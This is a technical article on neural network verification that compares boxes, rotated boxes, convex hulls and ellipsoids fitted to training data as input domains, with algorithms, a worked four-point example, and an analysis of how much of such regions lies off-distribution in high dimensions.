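# Boxes, convex hulls and ellipsoids fitted to training data as input domains for neural network verification

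## Why a proof about a neural network needs a stated set of inputs

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves in a required way. Researchers have applied it to networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, to image classifiers, and to filters that screen messages to chatbots. Each proof holds only for a stated set of inputs, so someone has to choose that set first. One way is to enclose data points, such as the network's training inputs, in a box, an ellipsoid, or their convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. When the data have hundreds of coordinates, these shapes contain many points that resemble no real input, and they may still miss most of the real inputs that arrive later.

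### The verification problem

A neural network is a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ that takes a list of n real numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and computes a list of m real numbers. It does this through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A popular one is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a very small example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), where one neuron doubles the input and adds 1 and the next applies ReLU. A classifier has one output for each class and predicts the class with the largest output.

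A verification problem has three ingredients: the network f, a set R of inputs, and a property P that the outputs should have. The claim to prove is

for every x in R, f(x) satisfies P.

The set R is the *verification domain*. Verification researchers also call it the precondition, and they call P the postcondition. R almost always contains infinitely many points, and a proof covers all of them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that a test covers one specific input vector. Even a million passed tests therefore don't show that the network satisfies P on the rest of R.

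A point of R whose output violates P is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to make the claim false. Albarghouthi gives the example of a program that adds 1 to its input, with the claim that the output is at most 1 whenever the input is at most 0.1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the claim is false. Lowering the input limit from 0.1 to 0 makes the claim true, although the program and the property are unchanged.

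### The three answers a verifier can give

A *verifier* is a program that takes f, R and P and either proves the property for every point of R, finds a counterexample, or gives up. The field's annual competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an "unknown" or a timeout, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

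The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately minimal verifier, entered by one of the organisers as a baseline, settled 1,551. Whether a property gets proved therefore depends on the tool as well as the network. The winner's score is also high partly because a set of problems enters the main track only if at least half of the competing teams vote for it.

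Verifiers can fail to reach an answer because computing the exact outputs of f on R takes too much computation. Many of them instead compute a simpler set that is certain to contain all of those outputs and usually contains more. If everything in this larger set satisfies P, the real outputs do too. If some point in it violates P, the result is inconclusive, because that point may not be a real output. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this outcome a false alarm.

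Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass x on unchanged, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron can only conclude that it lies between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 0.6. If the verifier splits the range of x in half and treats each half separately, it can bound the output between −0.5 and 0.5 on both halves, which completes the proof. *Branch and bound*, the method used by the best-performing tools in the competition, is based on this kind of splitting. It works until there are too many pieces to check within the time limit, and a larger R generally requires more pieces.

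A verifier's proof covers only the inputs in R, not those just outside it. The competition used to accept counterexamples slightly outside R, to allow for rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was a mistake because one tool could correctly prove the property on R while another returned a violation from just outside it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, counterexamples must lie inside R, with no tolerance.

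### Why R cannot simply be everything

R could contain every input the network could receive, which would seem the most cautious choice. For images, software commonly rescales each pixel to a number between 0 and 1, so R would be the set of all images with pixel values in [0, 1]. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied an Audi network that computes where a car should drive next. It reports that verification over this set always yields counterexamples, which experts reject because the images, for instance ones without any texture, are so far from anything a camera records.

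Most combinations of pixel values are noise. Albarghouthi makes this point about replacing a large image classifier with a smaller, faster one. The claim that the two agree on every possible image is almost certainly false, but they may disagree only on images nobody cares about.

A textureless image is an *off-distribution point*, meaning a point that the process behind the real inputs would never, or almost never, produce. When such a point violates the property, it is an *off-distribution counterexample*. The verifier is correct to return it, because the claim covered every point of R and this point is in R. But the engineers wanted to know how the network behaves on roads, and the counterexample doesn't help with that, because the property might still hold on every realistic image or fail on thousands of them.

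Nobody knows how to write down the set of realistic images, or of realistic images in which the road bends to the right, so we cannot define R that way. Cheng and colleagues call it practically impossible to express such a condition as constraints on pixels. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) argue that specifying the right inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the original task, which would make the neural network unnecessary. Albarghouthi, like some other verification researchers, thinks that stating the right claim is harder than proving it.

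### Where R can come from

Engineers can sometimes set limits on a network's inputs using physical quantities. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, they can specify that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly. They can't set comparable limits on pixels or words, so for those the input set R has to come from data.

The standard method uses one data point at a time. It starts with an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and a small number ε. The *ball* of radius ε around x₀ is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from its counterpart in x₀ by more than ε. (Researchers also use other distance measures, but this is the usual one, and it makes the "ball" a cube.) The property to prove, *local robustness*, is that the network assigns every image in the ball the same class as x₀. It is the most widely studied property in the field.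 In several of the competition's image problems, ε runs from 1/255 to 8/255, or one to eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

Every input in a small ball around x₀ looks practically the same as x₀, so nobody disputes what the correct output is. But small balls cover very little of the input space. One network in the 2026 competition classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could also prove robustness at radius 2/255 for 66.04% of the 10,000. Those proofs are 6,604 separate theorems, each about one photograph and its near-copies, so none of them applies to the next photograph someone takes.

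Geng and colleagues measured distances between images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training image closest to one test image of a 1 was at a distance of 0.5294, which means at least one pixel differed by more than half of the full brightness range. They also found an altered version of that training image, at a distance of only 0.2, that the network classified as an 8. Any ball around the training image in which the network provably answers 1 must therefore have a radius below 0.2, so it cannot contain the test image. They also compared pairs of images with the same label. In every class, even the closest pair was further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition.

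These distances depend on the single pixel that differs most, so two digits can look nearly identical and still be far apart. This makes the result weaker evidence about how varied handwriting is, but the result still holds for the balls, because they use the same distance.

A user can answer this objection by running the verifier on a ball around each new input as it arrives, but each guarantee then comes only after its input, and may come slowly or not at all. For the network with the 6,604 proofs, the verifier had still not decided 658 of the 10,000 photographs after 1,000 seconds each. This approach cannot show in advance that the network will behave well on a whole kind of input.

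A *fitted region* is an attempt to describe all inputs of one kind, such as harmful messages, as a single set R. Someone collects many messages that people have labelled harmful and computes one shape, R, that encloses them. A single proof would then establish that the network flags every point in R, whereas a proof over a small ball around one message could establish only that the network flags that message and whatever lies very close to it.

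There are intermediate cases between the two methods. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes the progression for boxes, which are sets in which every coordinate lies between a lower and an upper limit. First each data point has its own small cube, then its own box with sides of different lengths, and finally a single box covers a large part of the input space. All of these are mathematically boxes, so a verifier built for the cubes can usually accept the large box too, though it may not be able to prove anything about it.

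### Embeddings and hidden layers

Fitting a shape to raw inputs is awkward for images, which can have millions of pixels, and makes little sense for text, which is discrete. No sentence lies a thousandth of the way from "this is safe" to "this is unsafe", so a small ball around a sentence has no obvious meaning.

Researchers therefore often fit the region to an *embedding*, the vector by which a model represents a sentence or an image. Inputs with similar meanings are meant to get nearby vectors, so a shape around some of them might capture what they have in common. A small ball around one sentence's embedding may still not be useful because, as Flinkow and colleagues note, it may not contain the embedding of any other valid sentence. The competition's text problems, which Marco Casadio and co-workers designed, use fitted boxes instead. For each sentence, they generated variants with the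 same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They converted the variants into vectors with 30 coordinates and took the smallest box around them. The verifier must show that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover the model that computes the embeddings.

A region R can also be fitted at a *hidden layer*, which is any layer between a network's input and its output, because the values of its neurons also form a vector. Splitting the network at such a layer gives two functions, h from the input to the layer and g from the layer to the output, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). If R is fitted to the vectors h(x) for the data, and g(z) is proved to satisfy P for every z in R, then f(x) satisfies P for every input x whose vector h(x) lies in R. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, do this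 at the last hidden layer of classifiers that detect harmful prompts, with regions built from the vectors of known harmful prompts.

Cutting the network makes the verifier's job much easier, because only g remains to analyse, but R now contains vectors that no input produces, since a box has infinitely many points and there are only finitely many sentences up to any given length. A counterexample from the verifier may therefore correspond to no prompt, and Kezins and colleagues found no way to turn such a vector back into text.

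### Three questions about a fitted region

The input set R can include points unlike any real data. For example, if one person in a sample of a thousand adults is two metres tall and another weighs 45 kilograms, a box around the sample's heights and weights includes a person with both measurements. A property proved for the whole box also holds for the realistic inputs in it, so these points don't invalidate the proof. But if the verifier finds a counterexample, someone has to work out whether that input could ever occur.

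The *coverage* of a region R is the probability that it contains a new real input. A region that encloses all the training points may not contain most new ones, and this risk grows with the number of coordinates. ACAS Xu inputs have 5 coordinates, the competition's sentence vectors have 30, and its CIFAR-100 photographs have 3,072.

The size of R also affects whether the verifier can prove the property. A proof on a large region holds for every smaller region inside it. Enlarging R to gain coverage can make a true claim false by adding counterexamples, but it can't make a false claim true, because the existing counterexamples remain. The set of all pixel values in [0, 1] covers every possible image, and Cheng and colleagues got only counterexamples from it. A ball of radius 0.05 around a single handwritten 1 is far easier to prove things about, but it contains no other 1 in the data set.

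## How boxes, convex hulls and ellipsoids are fitted and given to a verifier

Fitting a region means computing a shape from a set of data points and putting it in a form that a verifier accepts. The shape also needs a *membership test*, which checks whether a new input lies inside it, because a proof over the region applies only to inputs inside the region. The N data points p₁, …, p_N have d coordinates each and can be raw inputs, embeddings or the values of a hidden layer.

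Fast verifiers handle some shapes much more easily than others. They start from the output and build a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds the network's output on R. (The product a·x multiplies matching coordinates of a and x and adds the results.) Then they compute this function's smallest value on R. If that value is at least 0.5, so is every output on R. For boxes, convex hulls and ellipsoids, a short formula gives the smallest value exactly.

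### Boxes

The smallest box containing the data runs from the lowest to the highest value in each coordinate. Computing it for N points with d coordinates takes one pass through the data, or about N × d comparisons. A new input is in the box if each coordinate is between its lower and upper limits. The linear function a·x reaches its minimum over the box when coordinates with a negative coefficient in a are at their upper limits and the others are at their lower limits.

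Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, fitted boxes to sentence embeddings. They chose boxes over ellipsoids because boxes take less computation, and they note that all verifiers accept boxes.

A single extreme point can move a side of the box a long way, and the enlarged box may then contain data points of the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues shrink the box to exclude these. For each unwanted point inside, they move one side of the box just past it, choosing the side whose move cuts off the fewest wanted points. The unwanted point is then immediately outside the box. A network's scores change continuously, so if it classifies the unwanted point correctly, it gives the same answer to points just inside the box, and the property fails there. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that no verifier could prove the property on such a box.

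### Rotated boxes

A box limits each coordinate separately, so it includes combinations of values that never occur, like the tall but very light person in the height and weight example. A rotated box reduces this problem when the coordinates are correlated, because its sides follow the directions in which the data vary most.

*Singular value decomposition* finds these directions. It factors the data matrix X, which has one row per point, as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, ordered by how far the data extend along them. Each row of XV contains one point's coordinates along these directions, and the minimum and maximum of each column are the bounds of the rotated box. This takes about N × d² operations when there are more points (N) than coordinates (d).

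The decomposition measures how far the data extend from the origin. If their average lies far from the origin, the first direction mostly points towards the average, however the data are spread around it. Subtracting the average from every point beforehand solves this. The definition by Casadio and colleagues applies the decomposition directly to the embeddings.

The stated goal is the tightest possible box, but the decomposition doesn't guarantee that. If the data are the four corners of a square with side 2, centred on the origin, plus the points (0.9, 0.9) and (−0.9, −0.9), the ordinary box is the square itself, with area 4. The two extra points make the data vary most along a diagonal, so the rotated box is a larger square turned by 45 degrees, with area 8. It's worth comparing the volumes of both boxes before choosing one.

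A verifier that only accepts axis-aligned boxes can still handle a rotated one. Let z = Vᵀx be the coordinates of x along the rotated box's axes. The region is an axis-aligned box in z. Since x = Vz, we can put a linear layer that multiplies by V in front of the network and verify f(Vz) over that box. The two problems are equivalent because each point of the rotated box corresponds to exactly one z in the axis-aligned box. A network trained on the rotated data z needs no extra layer.

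Merging the new layer with the network's own first layer helps. If the first layer computes Wx + b, the merged one computes (WV)z + b. Without the merge, a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron would first compute a range for every coordinate of x. Those ranges form an ordinary box around the rotated box, which loses the benefit of rotating.

The same trick works for any *zonotope*, the image of a cube under a linear map plus a shift, such as a rotated box. Adding the linear map as a first layer turns the zonotope back into a box, but this box has one coordinate for every column of the map, and there may be many more columns than d. Casadio and colleagues report that most leading verifiers don't accept zonotopes, and they used CORA, which does.

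### Two descriptions of the convex hull

The convex hull of a finite set of points has flat faces called *facets*, which in two dimensions are the edges of a polygon. One way to describe the hull is to list an inequality for each facet. A point is in the hull if it satisfies all of them.

A convex hull can have too many facets to compute. Casadio and colleagues rejected the hull because constructing it for N points with d coordinates takes about N^(d/2) operations, which is 10⁴⁵ for 1,000 points with 30 coordinates. That is a worst case, but the hull of a simple data set can also have a very large number of facets. For example, there are 60 points with 30 coordinates that have 1 or −1 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others, and their hull has 2³⁰ facets, more than a billion.

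The other description avoids facets. A point x is in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the data points:

x = λ₁p₁ + … + λ_N p_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1.

For the 60 points this takes 60 weights. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, use this form to keep an optimiser close to a model's training data, and they point out that it removes the need for explicit facets. Fitting the hull then only requires storing the data.

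Testing whether an input x lies in the convex hull means looking for nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and make x a weighted average of the data points. This is a *linear program*, an optimisation problem whose constraints and objective are all linear, with N unknowns and d + 1 equations. If no such weights exist, the solver can return a plane that separates x from all the data points, and checking that plane takes one dot product per data point. This takes much more computation than testing a box, but it runs only once for each new input.

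Each training point needs its own weight, so a training set of 50,000 photographs needs 50,000 weights. Maragno and colleagues reduce this number by starting with a small sample of the points and repeatedly adding one that could improve the best solution found so far. Every point they add is a corner of the full hull. They stop when no remaining point would help, and in their synthetic experiments the running time hardly changed as the data set grew. A verifier could use the same idea. A counterexample in the sample's hull is also valid for the full hull, but a proof over the sample's hull doesn't extend to the full hull until the check on the remaining points is complete.

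The paper also defines an enlarged hull, in which x may differ from a weighted average of the data by a vector s of length at most ε. It describes this as adding a small ball around each data point, but its formula admits every point within ε of any part of the hull. One can encode this set for a verifier by treating s as a second input and having the first layer subtract it from the weighted average.

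### Verifying over the weights

The weight description can also be used to pass the hull to a verifier. The weights λ become the input of the network, and an added first layer computes the weighted average λ₁p₁ + … + λ_N p_N. The verifier then has to prove the property for all weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, a set called a *simplex*.

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, built a verifier for this kind of input. Their simplex requires the weights to sum to at most 1, so feeding it all N weights would add the origin to the data. We can avoid this by eliminating the last weight. Since λ_N is 1 minus the sum of the others,

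x = p_N + λ₁(p₁ − p_N) + … + λ_{N−1}(p_{N−1} − p_N),

where the remaining N − 1 weights are non-negative and sum to at most 1. This is exactly the hull of the data.

A linear function on a convex hull reaches its minimum at one of the data points, so we can find the minimum by evaluating the function at all N points. The range of a first-layer neuron before ReLU over the hull therefore runs from its lowest to its highest value on the data.

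ReLU makes the problem nonlinear, and verifiers replace it with linear bounds. The standard upper bound is a straight line drawn from the neuron's lowest possible input to its highest. Singh and colleagues use a better one for simplex inputs. At a point with weights λ, the neuron's output is at most

λ₁r(p₁) + … + λ_N r(p_N),

where r(pᵢ) is the neuron's actual output at data point pᵢ. The bound holds because ReLU is a convex function, and the output of a convex function at an average is never more than the average of its outputs. They prove that no convex relaxation of a single neuron over a simplex can be tighter. It also needs few constraints. An equally tight description over a box needs exponentially many.

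For deeper layers, the method bounds the sum of all the neurons in a layer by the largest value this sum takes at the corners of the simplex that contains the layer's inputs. For the first layer these corners are the data points, but for later layers they generally aren't the outputs of any data point. Dividing the layer's outputs by that largest value puts them inside another simplex, which the next layer can use in the same way. Computing all the bounds once takes about as long as two backward passes through the network, which is twice as long as CROWN, a widely used method that α,β-CROWN builds on.

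Singh and colleagues tested the method on images whose pixels could change by a limited total amount, a region that is itself a convex hull. On CIFAR-10, their *verified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and provably robustly, was up to 14.4% higher than that of the best earlier methods with the same computing budget. They also tested a network that classifies photographs of food together with their recipes. The network represents a recipe by the average of its word vectors, so every recipe lies in the convex hull of the vocabulary's vectors. They tried to prove that the classification stays the same whatever the text, and verified accuracy rose by up to 25%. They fitted this hull to a vocabulary rather than to training inputs, but the computation is the same. Most points in the hull correspond to strings of words that nobody would write as a recipe.

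If a verifier accepts only boxes, letting each weight range freely between 0 and 1 drops the condition on their sum and can greatly enlarge the region. A user can instead put the condition into the property by adding an output that computes the sum of the N − 1 weights and asking the verifier to prove that either this sum exceeds 1 or the original property holds. This is equivalent to proving the original property over the hull, but the verifier may need to split the box many times.

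### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid is a ball that someone has stretched and rotated. We can write it as the set of points x with

(x − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1,

where c is the centre and Q is a d × d matrix that determines the shape. Its volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant of Q. The *enclosing ellipsoid* is the one with the least volume that contains all the data points.

Mathematicians have studied how to find the minimum-volume ellipsoid containing a set of points since at least 1948, according to *Computation of Minimum Volume Covering Ellipsoids*, which credits John with an early discussion. For N points with d coordinates each, *The Geometry of Differential Privacy* (2012) gives the running time of the fastest known exact algorithms as about d^O(d) × N, which is too slow for more than a few coordinates. Approximate algorithms take time proportional to N times a fixed power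 of d.

The best-known of these is Khachiyan's algorithm. It gives each data point a weight wᵢ and adjusts the weights as follows.

1. Start with all weights equal to 1/N.
2. Compute the weighted mean c and the weighted covariance matrix S of the data.
3. For each point, compute its squared distance mᵢ = (pᵢ − c)ᵀS⁻¹(pᵢ − c).
4. If the largest mᵢ is close enough to d, stop. Otherwise move some weight to the point with the largest mᵢ, taking it proportionally from the others, and go back to step 2.

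The stopping rule works because the weighted average of the mᵢ is always exactly d, so the largest mᵢ can't be below d. When it equals d, the ellipsoid of points with squared distance at most d contains all the data and has the least possible volume. If the algorithm stops early, we can enlarge the ellipsoid slightly to include the last few points. In 30 dimensions, stopping when the largest squared distance is 1% above d can leave the volume up to 16% above the minimum, because 1.01¹⁵ is about 1.16.

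Each round takes about N × d² operations if we compute all the distances from scratch. Källberg and Andrén, in *Active Set Strategies for the Computation of Minimum-Volume Enclosing Ellipsoids*, speed up a version of the algorithm by running it repeatedly on small subsets of the points. This works because at most d(d + 3)/2 points determine the ellipsoid, or 495 for 30 coordinates, and most of the others don't affect it. *Spherical Triangle Algorithm* (2018) instead finds the corners of the convex hull first and fits the ellipsoid only to those, which gives the same ellipsoid. This method was efficient in an experiment with 500 corners and many extra points generated as weighted averages of them. Such data favour the method because the extra points lie inside the hull by construction. It would save little on data where most points are corners.

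The *covariance ellipsoid* takes less computation to fit than the enclosing ellipsoid. It uses the ordinary mean c and covariance matrix S of the training data, so every point has weight 1/N. Its size is chosen separately. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) includes the points x whose *Mahalanobis distance*, √((x − c)ᵀS⁻¹(x − c)), is at most γ. A single extreme point affects this ellipsoid less than it affects the enclosing ellipsoid, which must contain it.

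We could choose γ so that the ellipsoid contains all the data or a given share p of the probability. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) gives two rules for the second case. If the inputs are Gaussian, γ² is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Without that assumption, γ² = d/(1 − p) is always large enough. For 30 coordinates and p = 0.95, the two values are about 43.8 and 600, and the second ellipsoid has about 10¹⁷ times the volume of the first. Both rules also assume that the true mean and covariance are known, but in practice they are estimated from the same data.

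To fit a minimum-volume ellipsoid in d dimensions, Todd and Yıldırım (2007), in *On Khachiyan's algorithm for the computation of minimum-volume enclosing ellipsoids*, require the points to span the whole space, which takes at least d + 1 of them. Fewer points lie in a flat subset, as two points in a plane lie on a line. Ellipsoids around them can be made as thin as we like, so no smallest one exists, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. This can easily happen with embeddings. For example, Casadio and colleagues make six variants of the sentence "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and the seven resulting vectors span at most six dimensions, however many coordinates they have.

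One solution is to fit the ellipsoid only within the flat subset, along the directions in which the data vary. Another is to add a small positive number to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, which gives the ellipsoid some thickness in the other directions. The data don't determine the right thickness, so whoever fits the region has to choose it.

An ellipsoid can be passed to a verifier by factoring Q as LLᵀ and writing x = c + Lu, where u lies in the unit Euclidean ball. The map from u to x becomes the network's first layer, and the ball becomes the input domain. The smallest value of a·x over the ellipsoid is a·c − √(aᵀQa). A verifier that accepts only boxes would have to replace the ball with the cube around it, which is much larger when d is large. Testing whether a new input is in the ellipsoid takes about d² operations.

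### Ellipsoids as quadratic constraints

An ellipsoid is defined by a quadratic inequality, which some verifiers can use directly. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) describes the whole verification problem with quadratic inequalities. The conditions r ≥ 0, r ≥ t and r² = t·r exactly describe a ReLU neuron with input t and output r. An ellipsoidal input region adds the single inequality 1 − (x − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − c) ≥ 0.

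The verifier then searches for a non-negative number, called a multiplier, for each of these inequalities, so that the sum of the multiplied inequalities implies the property. This search is a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Any multipliers that work give a valid proof. If none exist, the result is inconclusive, because the property can be true without having a proof of this form. The matrix has a row for every input and every neuron, so the method takes a lot of computation for large networks.

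An ellipsoid needs one multiplier, while a box needs one per coordinate, for the inequalities (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0, where lⱼ and uⱼ are the limits of coordinate j. For a region described by its facets, Fazlyab and colleagues multiply the facet inequalities in pairs, so a hull with m facets needs m(m − 1)/2 multipliers, which is infeasible for a billion facets. Describing the hull by weights instead reduces this number, because a simplex of N weights has only N facets.

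### A complete example with four points

Suppose the data are the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four ReLU neurons:

r₁ = ReLU(x₁), r₂ = ReLU(−x₁), r₃ = ReLU(x₂), r₄ = ReLU(−x₂).

Its output is their sum. One of r₁ and r₂ is always 0 and the other is |x₁|, so the output is |x₁| + |x₂|. The property to prove is that the output is at least 0.5. It holds at all four data points, where the output is 1.

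The axis-aligned box runs from −1 to 1 in both coordinates and has area 4. Singular value decomposition doesn't determine a unique rotated box, because the data have the same variance in every direction, so any rotation is valid. A rotation of 45 degrees gives a box of area 2 that coincides with the hull.

The hull is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, with area 2. In terms of weights, x₁ = λ₁ − λ₂ and x₂ = λ₃ − λ₄.

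For the enclosing ellipsoid, Khachiyan's algorithm starts with a weight of 1/4 on each point. The weighted mean is the origin, and the covariance matrix has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. All four squared distances equal d = 2, so the algorithm stops immediately. The enclosing ellipsoid is the disc of radius 1, with area π. The covariance ellipsoid is also a disc, but its size depends on the rule for γ. At p = 0.95, its radius is about 1.73 under the Gaussian rule and about 4.47 under the more cautious rule.

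The property fails on all three shapes. The origin is the midpoint of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so it lies in each shape, and the network's output there is 0. A verifier will correctly return a counterexample for each.

| Shape | Area | Smallest output | Largest output | Share of the area with output below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 4 | 0 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Disc | 3.14 | 0 | 1.41 | 15.9% |
| Convex hull | 2 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

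The violations fill the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| < 0.5, which has area 0.5. A tighter shape leaves out area near the edge, where the property holds, so a larger share of its points are violations.

Tighter shapes do help with upper limits on the output. Suppose the property is instead that the output is at most 1, which also holds at all four data points. It holds everywhere on the hull, but not on the box or the disc. The box contains (1, 1), where the output is 2, and the disc contains (0.71, 0.71), where it is about 1.41.

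The bound from Singh and colleagues proves this property on the hull without any splitting. Neuron r₁ outputs 1 at the first data point and 0 at the other three, so its output is at most λ₁. Likewise, r₂ ≤ λ₂, r₃ ≤ λ₃ and r₄ ≤ λ₄. The network's output is therefore at most λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄, which is 1. The standard straight-line bounds are weaker. They give r₁ ≤ (1 + x₁)/2 and r₂ ≤ (1 − x₁)/2, so r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1, and similarly r₃ + r₄ ≤ 1. They therefore show only that the output is at most 2, even on the hull.

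On the disc, the quadratic method can prove that the output y never exceeds √2. Let s₁ = r₁ + r₂ and s₂ = r₃ + r₄. Then

√2 − y = (1/√2) × [(1 − x₁² − x₂²) + (x₁² − s₁²) + (x₂² − s₂²) + (s₁ − 1/√2)² + (s₂ − 1/√2)²].

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equation. The term 1 − x₁² − x₂² is non-negative on the disc, and its multiplier is 1/√2. The conditions r₁² = x₁r₁ and r₂² = −x₁r₂ turn x₁² − s₁² into the square (x₁ − r₁ + r₂)², which can't be negative, and the same applies to x₂² − s₂². The last two terms are already squares, so √2 − y is non-negative on the disc. A semidefinite solver searches for multipliers like these.

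No method that fits a single convex region can make the original property hold, which requires an output of at least 0.5. Any convex region that contains (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also contains the origin, where the property fails. A user would have to enclose the points in several separate regions. That is justified if real inputs are always close to one of the four points, because the origin is then off-distribution. If real inputs can fall anywhere between the points, the network fails on some of them.

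## Theory: how much of a fitted region is unlike the data

Most fitted regions contain points that may resemble no real input, like the origin in the four-point example. How much of a region these points fill depends on its shape, the number of coordinates and how the data are spread out.

### Two meanings of "off-distribution"

A point can be off-distribution because real inputs almost never fall near it, or because no input corresponds to it at all.

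For images, the problem is usually that some inputs in the region are very improbable. Any list of pixel values between 0 and 1 becomes a valid image after rounding, so the network could be given random noise, but real inputs almost never look like that. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether a classifier of handwritten digits is always confident when it answers with a particular digit. When the verifier could search all images, its counterexamples were "often random noise and arguably of little value". The researchers then required the images to come from the data distribution, which they represented with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the data. They judged the new counterexamples much more meaningful, but they show only two.

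Casadio and colleagues point out that usually only "a tiny fraction" of the embedding vectors in a verified region map back to valid sentences. Measured by volume, the fraction is exactly zero, because valid sentences give only a finite set of points, which has no volume. It is zero even for a tiny cube around one sentence, so we can't use it to decide which of two regions is better.

This difference affects whether an attacker could use a counterexample that a verifier returns. An attacker can submit a noise image, but an embedding vector that matches no sentence can reach the classifier only if someone bypasses the embedding model. However, the classifier might fail in the same way on a real sentence whose vector is nearly identical.

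Low probability also needs a definition, since any single point of a continuous distribution has probability zero. One option is to use the *density*, the probability per unit of volume around a point. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) restricts the verifier to an *upper density level set*, which contains all points whose density exceeds a threshold. The user chooses the set's probability, such as 95%, and that determines the threshold.

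For a *standard Gaussian* distribution, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, these sets are balls around the mean. The density is highest at the mean, but in many dimensions samples almost never fall near it because the region around it has so little volume. A point can therefore have a high density and still be unlike any sample. For this reason, the calculations below compare a point's distance from the mean with the distances of real samples, to find how often a new sample would be as far out, or as close in.

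### Corners of boxes

Suppose the data fill a ball of radius 1 evenly. The smallest box around them is a cube with side 2. For an even number of coordinates d, the ball's share of the cube's volume is

π^(d/2) / ((d/2)! × 2^d).

| Coordinates | Ball's share of the cube | Distance from centre to corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3.16 |
| 30 | 2 in 10¹⁴ | 5.48 |
| 100 | 2 in 10⁷⁰ | 10 |

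As the number of coordinates d grows, the middle of each face of the cube stays at distance 1 from the centre, while the corners move out to distance √d. With 100 coordinates, practically all of the cube's volume is further from the centre than any data point.

How much of a fitted box is unlike the data depends on how the data are distributed. If the coordinates are independent and each is spread evenly between its limits, the box fits the data perfectly. Gaussian data are in between. The smallest box around 1,000 points with 30 independent standard Gaussian coordinates runs from about −3.24 to 3.24 in each coordinate. A point drawn uniformly from this box is about 10.2 from the centre, compared with about 5.4 for a data point, and a new sample would be that far out with probability below 10⁻⁸. The distances differ because only a few coordinates of a real sample are extreme, while a uniform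 draw from the box has many extreme coordinates at once.

### Correlated coordinates

Rotating a box to align with the data's principal axes can greatly reduce its volume when the coordinates are correlated. Suppose there are 30 coordinates, each with variance 1, and every pair has correlation 0.9. The variances along the principal axes are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The variance is 1 + 29 × 0.9 = 27.1 in the direction in which all the coordinates increase equally, and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in each of the other 29 directions.

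Now compare two boxes that both extend k standard deviations either side of the mean. Each side of the axis-aligned box has length 2k. The box along the principal axes has one side of length 2k√27.1 and 29 sides of length 2k√0.1. The ratio of their volumes is

√27.1 × (√0.1)²⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The extra volume of the axis-aligned box consists of points whose coordinates differ widely. The average difference between two coordinates is 0.36 in the data and 2 in the axis-aligned box with k = 3.

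Rotating the box doesn't remove its corners. If these data are Gaussian, measuring them along the principal axes in units of standard deviations gives 30 independent coordinates with variance 1, as in the Gaussian example above. A typical point of the rotated box is therefore still much further from the mean than a typical data point.

### Averages in convex hulls

The corners of a convex hull are data points, so it doesn't have the empty corners of a box. But it also contains averages of data points, which may not look like the data.

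Some sentence-embedding models use vectors with 384 coordinates. If data of this size are standard Gaussian, the squared length of a data point is the sum of 384 squared coordinates, each with mean 1, so it is about 384 and the length is about 19.6. Each coordinate of the midpoint of two data points has variance 1/2, so the midpoint's squared length is about 192 and its length is about 13.9.

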